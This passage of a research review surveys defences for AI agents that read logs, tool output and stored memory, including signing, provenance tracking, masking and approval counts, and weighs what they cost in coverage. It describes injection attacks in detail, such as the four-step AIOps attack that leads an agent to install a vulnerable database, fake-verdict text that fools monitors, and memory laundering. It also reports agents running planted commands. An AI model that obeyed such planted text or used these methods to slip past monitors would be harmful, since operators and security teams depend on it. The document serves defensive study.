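1. **Key.** The signature must be valid, and the company must accept that key for this purpose. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, tie each key to a particular job, so a log server's key couldn't sign an approval, for example.
2. **Hash.** The monitor hashes the query and the answer again and compares the results with the receipt.
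3. **Freshness.** The receipt must be recent, and nobody may have used it before.
4. **Outstanding call.** The answer must belong to a call that the agent made and that is still waiting for an answer.

Freshness checks are easy to get wrong. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested a system that accepted signed memory records up to 300 seconds old. A record dated 600 seconds in the future passed because its calculated age was negative. An attacker would have needed the signing key or an authorised signer to exploit this. Leong fixed the flaw by rejecting records dated more than five seconds ahead.

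The evidence for the last check comes from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed recorded AgentDojo runs through a monitor that flagged payments to unknown accounts and emails to unknown recipients. An account or address counted as known if it had already appeared in a field such as "recipient". They then planted one line, formatted like a directory entry, that named the attacker. With that line added, the monitor no longer flagged 94.0% of the 403 banking runs and 99.0% of the 203 office runs it had originally flagged.

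Accepting only tool results wouldn't have helped, because the planted line was itself a forged tool result. Kekatos and colleagues therefore required each value to come from a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted line then changed none of the verdicts. The monitor caught as many attacks as before and flagged no more harmless runs.

This test used recordings, so it doesn't show how a live attacker would adapt. The check also fails if an attacker can forge a matching lookup or take over the tool that answers it. The visitor's fake notice passes all four checks without any forgery or takeover, because the company really did query the log and the answer included the notice.

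### An honest signer and an attacker's words

Leong tested what happens when a legitimate system signs text supplied by an attacker. Three of the four models attempted the requested action in all 100 trials, and GPT-5-nano attempted it in 62. The signatures worked as designed and identified the system that had passed on the text, but they couldn't show that the text's author had the right to give orders.

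In another test, the agent's software already held a permit to delete files in one folder. Requests in signed text to delete files in that folder led to a deletion in 31 of 42 trials. The permit check stopped all 83 of the agents' attempts to delete files outside the folder. Limits on actions can contain this kind of attack, but they can't block an attacker's request for something the agent is allowed to do.

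The web server could reduce the problem by signing each field of a log entry separately, just as a guard could label each field. The signature on the browser field would then show only that a visitor sent that text.

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) goes further and gives untrusted text no signing key. It sorts data into seven categories, such as explicit user statements and verified tool results. All but two, the model's own prose and untrusted tool text, can be signed. The system's permanent memory accepts only signed entries, so text in those two categories can't enter it.

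In Maxwell's test, the memory accepted all 200 authorised entries and blocked all 100 unauthorised ones. Half of the blocked entries were model prose and half had forged keys. None was labelled as untrusted tool text, so the test didn't cover the category that matters most here. The design also depends on sorting entries correctly. If the company's software filed a log line as a verified tool result, the visitor's words would get a signature.

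### Why every path needs a check

A role can receive the same sentence from a tool, a stored note, another agent or a file. If a monitor checks only one of these paths, an attacker can use another. Leong's system checked signatures on memory records, but a fake tool response could bring the same text into the model's context unchecked. Leong published the study in August 2026 and, in an October revision, warned against citing the first version's headline results. The revision still lists the bypass as a design limit but gives no success rate for it.

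Leong also simulated a signature check on several paths, using prewritten conversations and 37 models. Without the check, attacks succeeded 45.2% of the time on average. Replacing unsigned text with a warning cut this to 2.5%, and none of the 10,245 attacks planted in a memory record or a tool response succeeded. Those attacks repeated a small number of prompts, and the simulation identified unsigned text perfectly, so a real system would probably do worse. Where attacks still succeeded, the rest of the conversation was enough to prompt the action. In one scenario, GPT-4o-mini acted every time even though the attacker's entry was no longer in the task list.

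Maxwell runs the signing software as a separate program between the agent and its tools. He notes that this covers everything only if the agent has no other route to the outside world, such as direct command-line access.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, propose checks on prompts, tool calls, data and the agent's stored context. They report that their system stopped every attack in 174 tests without blocking any legitimate operation. Rajagopalan works for a security vendor, MACAW Security. The system can also require signed proof that an earlier step is complete, such as anonymising records before exporting them. This proof shows that the step ran, but not that it removed every name.

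Even with a signature at every step, a value can change along the way. Zheng and Yang give the example of a payment to "merchant 9". A gateway approves it, and an adapter then replaces the name with a bank account number and signs the result. An attacker who controls the adapter can insert their own account number, and the signature will still be valid. Zheng and Yang's system therefore requires a trusted directory to sign a separate statement that the account belongs to merchant 9.

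### Summaries and stored notes

The original signature does not cover a summary, because a summary is a new text with a new hash. If the company's log analyst summarises the fake notice and signs the summary, the planner receives a valid signature from a trusted agent. That signature does not show that the claim came from a visitor.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls this *laundering*. In one example, a web page tells an agent to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent saves this as a note in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups and the agent sends the list. A trusted tool can launder text too, by returning something an attacker gave it. An attacker can also plant the same claim in several places so that it appears to have independent support.

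When the agent first stores an item, Louck's system, TMA-NM, records where the item came from. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted item is also untrusted. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on a list of authoritative sources and all its inputs are trusted. The company should keep its log tool off that list, because a trusted query can still return text written by a visitor.

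Across eight models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time with no defence and 47% of the time with a defence that traced how one item led to another. None succeeded against TMA-NM in 192 attempts on each of the three routes. Louck wrote the benchmark and chose how to implement the competing defences, so an independent test could produce a smaller gap. TMA-NM restricts only consequential actions, such as payments, so false notes can still influence an agent's answers, and the company's report writer would still be exposed to them.

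### Three ways to endorse unsigned data

A signatures-only rule would reject a lot of accurate information, so most systems need a way to endorse some of it.

| Method | Rule | Assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A person approves one exact action | The person can judge it | The person approves from habit or on false evidence |
| Independent agreement | At least two trusted sources confirm a value | The sources don't share an origin | Both copied the same mistake |
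| Release of one value | A trusted issuer allows one value into one field | The issuer and the limits are right | A false value falls within the limits |

In Louck's version of human approval, each approval covers one tool, value and amount, and works only once. If an attacker later changes the recipient of a payment, the approval no longer applies. This doesn't help if the person approved the wrong recipient. Habit is a serious problem, since the paid testers in Anthropic's comparison rarely refused dangerous commands. Acharya and Gupta add that a malicious tool description can get the model to skip the request for approval. Ordinary code should therefore decide when to ask for it.

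There is little data on how well approval stops attacks, partly because common benchmarks don't test this. Kekatos and colleagues found that every AgentDojo run contains only one user message, so the user can never answer a proposal. On τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail tasks, users gave permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs, but those runs contain no labelled attacks.

Requiring sources to agree takes less human work. In Louck's example, an internal registry and a bank both confirm a payee. When he removed this method from TMA-NM, attacks still failed, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. But it is hard to check whether the sources are independent. At the company, five roles mentioned an approved test, and all five mentions came from the same log line.

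Software can detect some copies. Maxwell's system groups web pages with similar wording and counts each group as one source. It recognised every set of copies when light edits had changed about 15% of the text, but only 40% of sets at about 30%, and none at about 45%. A language model can easily rewrite that much of a page. Louck counts only trusted sources, so an attacker's copies add nothing. However, two trusted databases may still import the same faulty record.

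The narrowest method endorses a single value for one purpose. Zheng and Yang do this with a signed credential that names the user, agent, task, source, tool and target field. The credential also contains a hash of the exact value, a limit the value must meet, and an expiry time. FIDES is broader because, under one policy, it can accept any true-or-false answer from an untrusted source.

Zheng and Yang's system allowed no harmful action in 2,560 simulated attacks and completed all 700 ordinary tasks, 300 of which used such a release. They designed the tests to check whether the software followed its own rules, so the results don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. A credential also doesn't make a value true, so an inflated invoice amount will pass if it is below the limit and the issuer doesn't notice it.

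The company could use this method to give its planner the number of failed logins from 203.0.113.9. An employee would still have to confirm the claim that the security team approved a test.

### How common signed tool output is

Signed releases are the most established of the four. Aun and colleagues describe signing systems for software packages and catalogues of agent skills. Signed receipts are at an earlier stage. Maxwell's system can read and write the Agent Execution Receipt format, which is still a draft.

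It is unclear how many deployed tools sign the data they return, or whether the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification provides for it. Acharya and Gupta count more than 177,000 registered MCP tools but present signed definitions and signed messages as proposals from researchers. The systems described here also add signatures outside the protocol. Basu puts them in the agent's runtime, Maxwell in a separate program, and Rajagopalan and Rao in adapters that leave the protocol unchanged.

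A company that wants to require signatures may therefore have to add them itself. It can sign data from its own inventory and servers at the source. For an outside threat feed, it can sign only a record of what it received, unless the publisher agrees to sign the feed.

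## Can analysis, monitoring and reporting roles do without unsigned data?

The company can sign its web server's log, but the log will still contain whatever visitors type. The planner and the action checker can often use a count of failed logins or an entry in a register instead of that text. This is harder for the log analyst, the monitoring role and the report writer, because they have to find out what visitors did, and some of the evidence is in what the visitors typed.

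Analysis, monitoring and reporting roles can't do without unsigned data altogether, but they can probably do much of their work from the parts of a log that visitors don't write, and open the rest only when they need it. There is fairly good evidence for this with ordinary faults, such as a crashed service, but little with intrusions.

### Evidence that the attacker writes

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists log fields that a remote attacker can fill in, including the browser field, the requested web address, the request body and attempted usernames. An attacker who plants text on a web page has to wait for an agent to visit it, whereas text in a log reaches the agent automatically. The same request can carry both an attack and an instruction to the analyst to ignore that attack.

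Withholding these fields would hide evidence. In an SQL injection attempt, for example, the database command is part of the text the visitor sent. Without that text, the log might show only a request and an error code.

Error messages are exposed too. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, attacked agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. Their attack works as follows:

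1. The attacker probes the target's public website to find out what software it runs.
2. The attacker sends faulty requests, so that the server logs error messages containing the attacker's text. The text suggests a false cause for a fault and a repair, such as going back to an older version of the database.
3. The attacker requests many pages that don't exist. The burst of errors triggers an alert, which starts the agent.
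4. The agent reads the log and installs the older version, which has a known security flaw.

The attacker needs no account and no knowledge of the agent. The planted text offers what looks like an easy solution to the agent's task instead of telling the agent to abandon it. Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and report that it could get past injection detectors from Microsoft and Meta. The visitor's fake notice at the company works similarly, by giving the analyst a convenient explanation for the failed logins.

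### Classification, summaries and recommended responses

Pandey and Bhujang measured how planted text affects three tasks. Classification is close to the monitoring role's work, summarisation to that of the log analyst and report writer, and recommending a response to the planner's. For each task they generated 200 synthetic logs, 120 of which recorded attacks. They added planted text to one field of each malicious log and gave the logs to GPT-4o-mini under four defences:

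- **Plain:** the fields go into the prompt as they are.
- **Tagged:** tags surround each field, and the prompt warns that the contents are untrusted.
- **Scrubbed:** the fields have tags, and a filter also replaces text that looks like an instruction.
- **Fixed answers:** the fields have tags, and the answer must be a set label or a prewritten sentence.

Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked in classification and rarely worked elsewhere. Text that imitated encoded data never worked at all. Text that falsely claimed to come from security staff worked much more often, as did text that imitated the end of the log followed by a finished verdict.

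| Task | Planted text | Plain | Tagged | Scrubbed | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification | Fake verdict | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarisation | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarisation | Fake verdict | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response | Fake verdict | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

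In classification, an attack succeeds if the model labels it benign. Tags helped a lot against false authority, but fixed answers did worse than tags alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model that has accepted the false claim leans towards "benign" when it has to choose a label. As with the quarantined reader, a restricted answer can still be wrong. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, as most of the rates are uncertain by 7 to 9 percentage points either way.

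Summaries were the most vulnerable. With no defence, the fake verdict succeeded 96% of the time, but the summaries rarely described the log as benign. They left the attack out, played it down or described it as needing no action. Software that searches summaries for the word "benign" would miss nearly all of these failures.

Attacks on recommended responses succeeded less often, but whenever one succeeded, the system advised taking no action against a real attack. Tags barely reduced the fake verdict's success rate here, while scrubbing cut it from 39% to 8%.

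These exact rates probably don't apply to current models. GPT-4o-mini is old and small, and Pandey and Bhujang's own results show how quickly such figures go out of date. A simulator they built from earlier findings predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in undefended classification, but the real model's rate was zero. Their tables also omit the model's results on the 80 harmless logs, so a defence that made it treat every log as an attack would still score well.

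### Agents that run commands from logs

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as agents that debug cloud systems. Shah planted 32 texts in logs, error reports and similar records and ran each text five times, for 160 trials per model and condition. The test software intercepted the agents' commands instead of running them.

In the first condition, the agent could investigate and fix problems. In the second, the prompt told it to report its findings and not fix anything. In the third, the prompt told it to carry out any fix it identified. The table covers the first two conditions.

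| Model | Planted command, may fix | Any dangerous command, may fix | Dangerous command on harmless logs, may fix | Planted command, report only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
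| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

For the third condition, Shah reports attack results only for the six texts designed to make the agent run an attacker's code. Gemini tried to run the code in all 30 trials, and the two Claude models never did.

Telling an agent to only report prevented nearly all executions of the planted commands, except with Llama. But Shah measured whether agents ran the commands, not what they concluded, so an agent that recommended the attacker's fix in its report would have counted as safe.

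Recognising planted text didn't make a model immune to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the text in 72% of trials and never ran the planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19% of trials, and it ran none on harmless logs. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on logs with planted text, so the planted text may not have been the cause.

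Shah recommends using read-only tools where possible, requiring human confirmation before any change to infrastructure, and checking commands against a policy. The company's log analyst and monitoring roles should have no tools that change anything, whatever they are allowed to read.

### Screening and sanitising logs

In Shah's test of commercial filters, Azure's detected one of the 32 planted texts, Google's detected none, and Amazon's didn't inspect tool results. Shah reports that the filters caught the same texts outside a log, so the surrounding timestamps and error codes seem to have disguised them.

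*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a filter designed for logs. The filter uses a language model to judge whether a log entry describes a security event or contains instructions from an attacker. It caught 94.5% of 200 hostile inputs, compared with 25% for the same model without the filter, and blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The median time per call rose from 0.3 to 14 seconds.

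Most of that success may not carry over to the company's problem. Koutidis and colleagues took their hostile inputs from public collections of harmful requests and wrapped them in log formats. The visitor's fake notice, by contrast, mostly describes an event that never happened, so it could easily look like an ordinary log entry.

Blocking also gives attackers a new way to hide, because the main model never receives an input that this filter blocks. An attacker could add an obvious instruction to a malicious request so that the filter removes the whole entry. The company should therefore treat every blocked entry as an alert.

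Pasquini and colleagues instead propose AIOpsShield, a defence that sanitises telemetry (logs, measurements and records of requests) before the agent reads it. It relies on telemetry having a regular structure and on text from users playing little part in diagnosing most faults. They report that AIOpsShield blocked their attacks without affecting the agents' normal performance on established benchmarks.

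The second assumption makes sense when a server has run out of memory, but it is much weaker for an intrusion, because the user's text may be the best evidence of what happened. This result is therefore encouraging for IT-operations agents, but it doesn't show that the company's log analyst could work from sanitised logs.

### Typed records with the text stored separately

He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, take a middle course. The system keeps the free text, but the agent doesn't receive it unless it asks:

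1. The server's software writes each event as a typed record. Its fixed fields might give the service, its old state, its new state and an exit code.
2. The software signs the records in batches and links each batch to the previous one with a hash, which exposes later changes and most deletions.
3. Long or unstructured text, such as error traces and the bodies of web requests, goes into separate storage. The typed record holds a reference to it, including its length and hash.
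4. When an agent asks about a period of time, a verifier checks the signatures and the sequence. It reports the coverage as complete, truncated, tampered or gap.
5. If the agent needs the text, it requests that item. The system checks the hash and delivers the text inside markers that label it as untrusted.

The coverage report helps an agent tell a quiet period from missing data. In a test by He and Yu, agents answered 60 questions about whether a healthy service had failed. They blamed a healthy service 26.7% of the time with ordinary telemetry and never with the new system. In 30 further trials, the researchers cut network connections so that records went missing, and the verifier flagged the missing data every time.

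Agents also diagnosed faults well without reading much text. Researchers He and Yu caused 120 faults in test systems and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed causes and false ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.78 with plain text logs, 0.87 with standard structured logs, 0.90 with the typed records, and 0.95 when the system also worked out how the services depended on each other.

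Those faults were crashes, memory leaks, network delays and configuration errors, which software can easily record as changes of state. None was an intrusion. An analyst might spot password guessing from typed records, because repeated attempts can be counted, but could miss an attack that consists of one unusual request.

Typed data can also be false. *HunterAgent* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs attacks from several kinds of records. In tests, forged records of network connections cut the system's precision by 8.7 percentage points, even though it partly made up for them by checking other records. He and Yu's signatures wouldn't prevent such a forgery if the attacker controlled the machine that signs.

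### What changes when an agent opens the text

He and Yu planted instructions in request headers and error traces and ran 50 trials with each format. The attack succeeded 39 times with plain logs, 31 times with structured logs and never with their system. In 48 of the 50 trials with their system, the agent didn't open the stored text, which is good evidence that agents can often avoid it. The attack also failed in the other two, but that is almost no evidence about what happens when agents read the text, because two failures would happen 9% of the time even if the attack normally succeeded 70% of the time.

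The wording of stored text can't influence the model until the agent opens it. After that, the agent depends on the untrusted-data markers and its own training, because the hash shows only that the attacker's words are intact. The markers offer no formal guarantee, as He and Yu acknowledge. In Pandey and Bhujang's summarisation test, the fake verdict still succeeded 75% of the time despite similar tags and warnings.

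The company's log analyst should therefore record a first finding from the typed fields before anyone opens a visitor's text. A separate quarantined reader can then answer a specific question about the text. If the answer changes the analyst's conclusion, an employee can compare the two versions and see which piece of text caused the change. The first finding also keeps the integrity level of the typed fields under the combination rule, because no visitor's text contributed to it.

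### Checking evidence before it enters the prompt

In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) built an agent that investigates anyone who touches a decoy. The decoy is an online folder of fake financial files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. They divide the fields of each log entry by who supplies them. The cloud provider supplies the time, source address, access key, account, folder, action and error code, while the client supplies the name of the requested file and the browser field.

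The system uses only fields from the provider to decide which events belong together, so attackers can't disguise a series of actions by changing the text they send. Before the model writes its report, ordinary code builds a prompt from the evidence the agent has collected. If a field has no value, the code leaves it out of the prompt, because a model given an empty field tends to make up a plausible value. Every factual claim in the report has to follow from an item in the evidence.

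Manivannan and Alharthi staged ten incidents and found no unsupported claims in any of the agent's reports. The agent reconstructed nine incidents completely. In the tenth, the intruder waited 20 minutes between listing the files and downloading them, and the agent treated this as two separate incidents. The evidence is limited because Manivannan and Alharthi scored the reports themselves, didn't compare the agent with another system and didn't name the models they used.

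Most of the prototype's protection against planted text is still only planned. The plan is to shorten text from clients, escape it (neutralise characters that software might treat as commands), and put it in a marked part of the prompt. The prototype does none of this and still passes file names to the model.

Their rule that claims must follow from the evidence also has a gap. "The security team approved this test" follows from the browser field, which is part of the company's evidence even though a visitor supplied it. The rule would work better if each item also recorded who supplied it. The code could then accept the statement that a visitor claimed the team had approved the test, but reject the statement that the team approved it.

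### What each role at the company receives

The company's report writer has a floor of 1, so it can't read the analyst's level 0 summary. But if the web server signs each log field separately, the company can assign level 1 or higher to the fields that the server fills in.

| Information | Monitoring role | Log analyst | Report writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times, source addresses, login results and counts | Receives | Receives | Receives |
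| Attempted usernames | Number tried, and how many match real accounts | Same, with the text on request | Same as monitoring role |
| Browser field and requested address | Length, and any match with a known attack pattern | Same, with the text on request | Withheld; code can add a quotation afterwards |
| Threat feed | Whether the source address is listed | Checked fields of the entry, marked unsigned | Same as log analyst |
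| Signed inventory | How important the machine is | Full entry | Machine's name and owner |
| Analyst's findings | Not needed | Writes them | Receives separate claims with sources |

"On request" means a quarantined reader opens the text and answers in a fixed form. Its answer stays at level 0 until an employee endorses it, even if the analyst finds it convincing.

In the monitoring role, ordinary code should raise the alarm when failed logins pass a set number. The model can add context or raise the alert's priority, but only an employee should be able to lower the priority. The fake notice then can't turn the burst of failed logins into a low-priority alert. But employees will have to deal with more harmless alerts, and the monitoring role will miss an attack that appears only in the text and matches no known pattern.

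**Log analyst.** Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields behind any conclusion that an event is benign. The company's code can then check those citations. If the only evidence that an event was an "approved test" comes from a field that visitors fill in, the code should reject the conclusion and refer it to an employee. The analyst can still report the text in that field as evidence that someone may be trying to mislead the investigation.

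The **report writer** should receive individual claims with their sources instead of the analyst's prose. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe "authority collapse", in which a system stores a claim but loses the limits that its source placed on it. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, they cite tests in which this happened with 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. They suggest tracking the source of each claim, or summarising trusted and untrusted text separately so that one untrusted line doesn't lower the trust label of the whole summary.

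### Marking unverified claims and withheld sources

Many operations agents produce advice or a diagnosis and leave any changes to people. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, examined 22 systems that use language models and found only two with permission to change anything. They recommend that an investigation separate observed facts, each with its source and time period, from inferences, each with a stated uncertainty. The company's reports also need to mark claims by outsiders and sources that the report writer couldn't read.

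| Entry in the report | Mark | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.9 made 412 failed login attempts between 02:10 and 02:40 | Recorded by the server, valid signature | Login records, coverage complete |
| The address is on a list of password attackers | Unverified, unsigned | Threat feed |
| The logins were probably an attack | Inference by the log analyst | The two entries above |
| A visitor's request mentioned an approved security test | Unverified claim by an outsider; no match in the security team's register | One browser field |
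| Other text from visitors in this period | Withheld from the report writer | Separate storage, open to employees |

Ordinary code should add the marks and the list of withheld sources, because a misled model might leave them out. It can also add the visitor's exact words to the finished report as an escaped quotation. Manivannan and Alharthi argue that a report should reproduce planted text, since suppressing evidence is also a failure. The quotation needs to keep its level 0 label, or an agent that later reads the report could treat it as the company's own statement.

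Marks like these help only if people pay attention to them. Pandey and Bhujang recommend showing where each field came from, but they didn't test whether this changes what human readers conclude. A manager in a hurry may read "approved security test" and skip the mark beside it. The report should put the warning in the sentence itself, as the fourth entry does by attributing the claim to a visitor's request.

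The wording also has to distinguish a search that found nothing from a source that nobody searched. "No match in the register" is correct only if the code searched the whole register for the relevant dates. If the register was offline, the entry should read "register not checked", and whether the test was approved remains unknown.

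## How much coverage does restriction cost?

A list of withheld sources shows where a report has gaps, but not how much the company loses through them. Coverage is the share of the facts, events or tasks a role is responsible for that it can still handle under a restriction. At the invented company, it can shrink in three ways:

- Tasks fail. The planner can't block 203.0.113.9, because nothing it may read mentions the failed logins.
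- Events go unseen. A visitor sends one malicious request, the monitoring role never reads the text that gives it away, and nobody investigates.
- Work moves to people. An employee has to read the log and approve the block.

Most tests of restricted agents count failed tasks, and a few count human interventions, but unseen events are much harder to count.

### Why unseen events are hard to notice

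A gap in monitoring is harder to notice than a failed task or work that moves to people. A failed task usually leaves a sign, such as an error message or a colleague asking where the email is. Work that moves to people is even more visible, because they see the approval requests. But if the monitoring role never reads the request that carried an attack, its report for that night looks the same as it would for a quiet night.

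A log of withheld items, such as the one GitHub's gateway keeps, shows how much a filter removed but not which items mattered. Finding that out would require someone to read the items, which the company set up the monitoring role to avoid.

Agent benchmarks don't help much either, because each task starts with a user's request and has a known correct result, and nobody requests the detection of an attack they don't know about. To measure this loss, the company could replay old incidents that were discovered another way, such as through a customer's complaint, and compare what the role finds with and without the withheld text. It could also stage attacks that leave evidence only in that text.

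### Web tasks that need hidden text

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports failures separately for tasks that need untrusted text and tasks that don't. Their system, UCM, replaces the untrusted parts of a web page with placeholders before the agent sees the page. The agent can ask a quarantined model about a placeholder, but the answer must be true or false, a number, a date or a choice from a list.

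The evaluation used ten purpose-built websites, including a bank, a shop and a forum, with ten tasks for each. Half of the tasks, such as filtering a shop's products by size, needed only trusted parts of the page. The other half, such as finding out how many votes a forum post had, needed hidden text. The three agents tested were based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

In both groups, the agents completed about as many tasks with UCM as without it. The typical cost per task rose by between 5% and 84%, depending on the agent and the group. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, possibly because a masked page has less clutter to distract the agent.

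Nikolić and colleagues then tried 41 kinds of task on GitLab, a real platform for software projects. The agents gave up on four of them. One was to find the email address of the person with the most commits, and another was to find that person's full name. All four needed free text, which the quarantined model may not return. When a user could approve the exact text before the agent read it, the agents completed as many tasks as they did without UCM, but the approvals added work for the user.

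These are good results, but they depend on correct labels. Nikolić and colleagues assumed that website owners would mark the untrusted parts of their pages, and labelled GitLab by hand. In a separate test with planted attacks, they deliberately labelled one untrusted element as trusted. Attacks then succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 0% under correct labels and 17% with no defence.

The four GitLab failures are probably the best guide to how restriction would affect the company's log analyst. An analyst who asks what happened on the payments server often can't list the possible answers in advance, unlike someone who asks how many votes a post has and knows the answer is a number.

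### The same websites with stricter masking

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, measured a much larger loss on nearly the same set of tasks. Their system, SA-CUA, controls a computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. It hides the content of every page and document, then uncovers the parts its rules identify as trusted. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack. CaMeL-CUA adapts CaMeL to computer use.

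| Tasks | Planner | No defence | SA-CUA | CaMeL-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of the UCM website tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | 90.9% | 50.5% | 9.1% |
| 99 of the UCM website tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.9% | 49.5% | 19.2% |
| 36 desktop tasks (OSWorld) | Qwen3.8-27B | 58.3% | 30.6% | 8.3% |
| 36 desktop tasks (OSWorld) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.3% | 38.9% | 8.3% |

Some of these tasks require the agent to act on untrusted information that it can't verify. In others, the masking hid ordinary controls that the agent needed, such as the buttons for sorting flights by price or cancelling a calendar event. This second problem comes from imperfect labels rather than from the rule itself.

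Both systems can use a language model to write the labelling rules, and Seip and colleagues compared the results on web pages they had labelled by hand. With GPT-5.6 Luna writing the rules, SA-CUA left no untrusted free text visible but hid 56% of the trusted elements. UCM's method hid only 5% of the trusted elements but left 37% of the untrusted free text visible. Nikolić and colleagues had found far fewer misses in their own test on three websites. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Seip and colleagues count anything an outsider can influence as untrusted.

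A company that can't get good labels therefore has to choose between hiding the material it is unsure about, which will lose a lot of harmless work, and showing it, which will let some planted text through.

### A payment that fails by design

In one of the website tasks, the agent must send $100 to Whole Foods Market using the correct account number. The number appears only in a list of past transactions, which counts as untrusted. SA-CUA can extract the number but may not use it in a payment until it has been checked against a trusted source. No such source exists, so SA-CUA fails the task, while the undefended agent completes it.

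The benchmark counts this refusal as a loss, although a careful accountant might also refuse to make the payment. A system that accepted any well-formed account number could make it, but would be vulnerable to the invoice attack that Girrens and Wang describe.

The rule also hides some of the agent's own work. SA-CUA masks the terminal after the agent runs code typed directly into it, because such code can print anything. In one case, the agent installed a package and then couldn't read the result of its test.

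The loss is much smaller when a trusted source does exist. In another task, the user wanted the vim-commentary plugin, and a forum thread gave a download address with "tpepe" where the real one has "tpope". The address didn't match what the planner's model had learned in training. SA-CUA searched GitHub to confirm the correct name, then installed the real plugin.

Across 78 tasks with substituted values like this one, SA-CUA completed 50.9% with Qwen3.8-27B and 69.2% with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 53.4% and 60.3% for the undefended agent. Attacks succeeded against the undefended agent on about two in five tasks, but SA-CUA stopped every attack. SA-CUA did much worse on the email tasks, which were long and involved a heavily masked inbox, completing only 8% with Qwen and 36% with Luna.

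The completion rate also depends on how precisely the user words the request. In a different set of attacked tasks, SA-CUA completed nearly all of those where the user gave the exact value to use. When the user only described the value, the rate fell to 83.3% with Qwen3.8-27B and 61.5% with GPT-5.6 Luna. This is a problem for monitoring, where the request has to be very vague because nobody knows in advance which address or phrase an attack will use.

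Seip and colleagues gave ten of their hardest attacks to Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's standard safeguards and no masking. It resisted all ten and completed all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 sent a sales report to an impostor in two of its ten. The Opus 5 result offers some support for unrestricted reading, since masking gives up a lot of coverage for little benefit if the strongest models rarely obey planted text. But ten attempts are too few to establish that, because a model that fell for one attack in four would still resist all ten about 6% of the time.

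### Counting the approvals

A restricted agent can often finish a blocked task if a person approves the next step. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to restricted agents because they ignored this. In the tests by Costa and colleagues, for example, FIDES received no human help, while the ordinary agent could do anything without asking. Real coding assistants usually ask before changing something.

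Kolluri and colleagues therefore propose two measures. One is the total number of times a person has to step in during tasks that the agent completes. The other, for a benchmark with $n$ tasks, is the share completed with at most $k$ interventions each:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ interventions}}{n}$$

The agent works alone when $k = 0$. With no limit on $k$, the measure shows what the agent can do if somebody approves everything it needs.

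The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES. FIDES's planner isn't shown the security policies and encounters them only when a tool call violates one. Prudentia's planner is shown each tool's policy and has to write down why it needs a hidden text before opening it. It can then ask the user to endorse the text instead of approving each action that follows. Suppose a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items. If the planner opens the email without asking, its own label drops and the user has to approve ten actions. Endorsing the email first requires only one decision.

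The results below are for GPT-5 on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Completed alone | Completed with unlimited help | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

All three restricted agents do more without approval than an agent that always asks for it, and none completes fewer tasks overall. Labels can therefore reduce the need for approvals, although they are usually seen only as a drawback. A company that would let its agents act without any approval wouldn't gain this benefit.

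Prudentia's advantage also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks alone and needed 23.8 interventions, while FIDES completed 50.3% and needed 7.8. GPT-4o, the older model, seems to have handled the extra planning badly, although it completed more tasks overall with Prudentia when it could ask for help.

The number of interventions understates the workload because it leaves out failed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues observed that failing agents often tried blocked actions repeatedly, and assumed that a person would notice and stop the agent. That is plausible, but it still takes the person's time.

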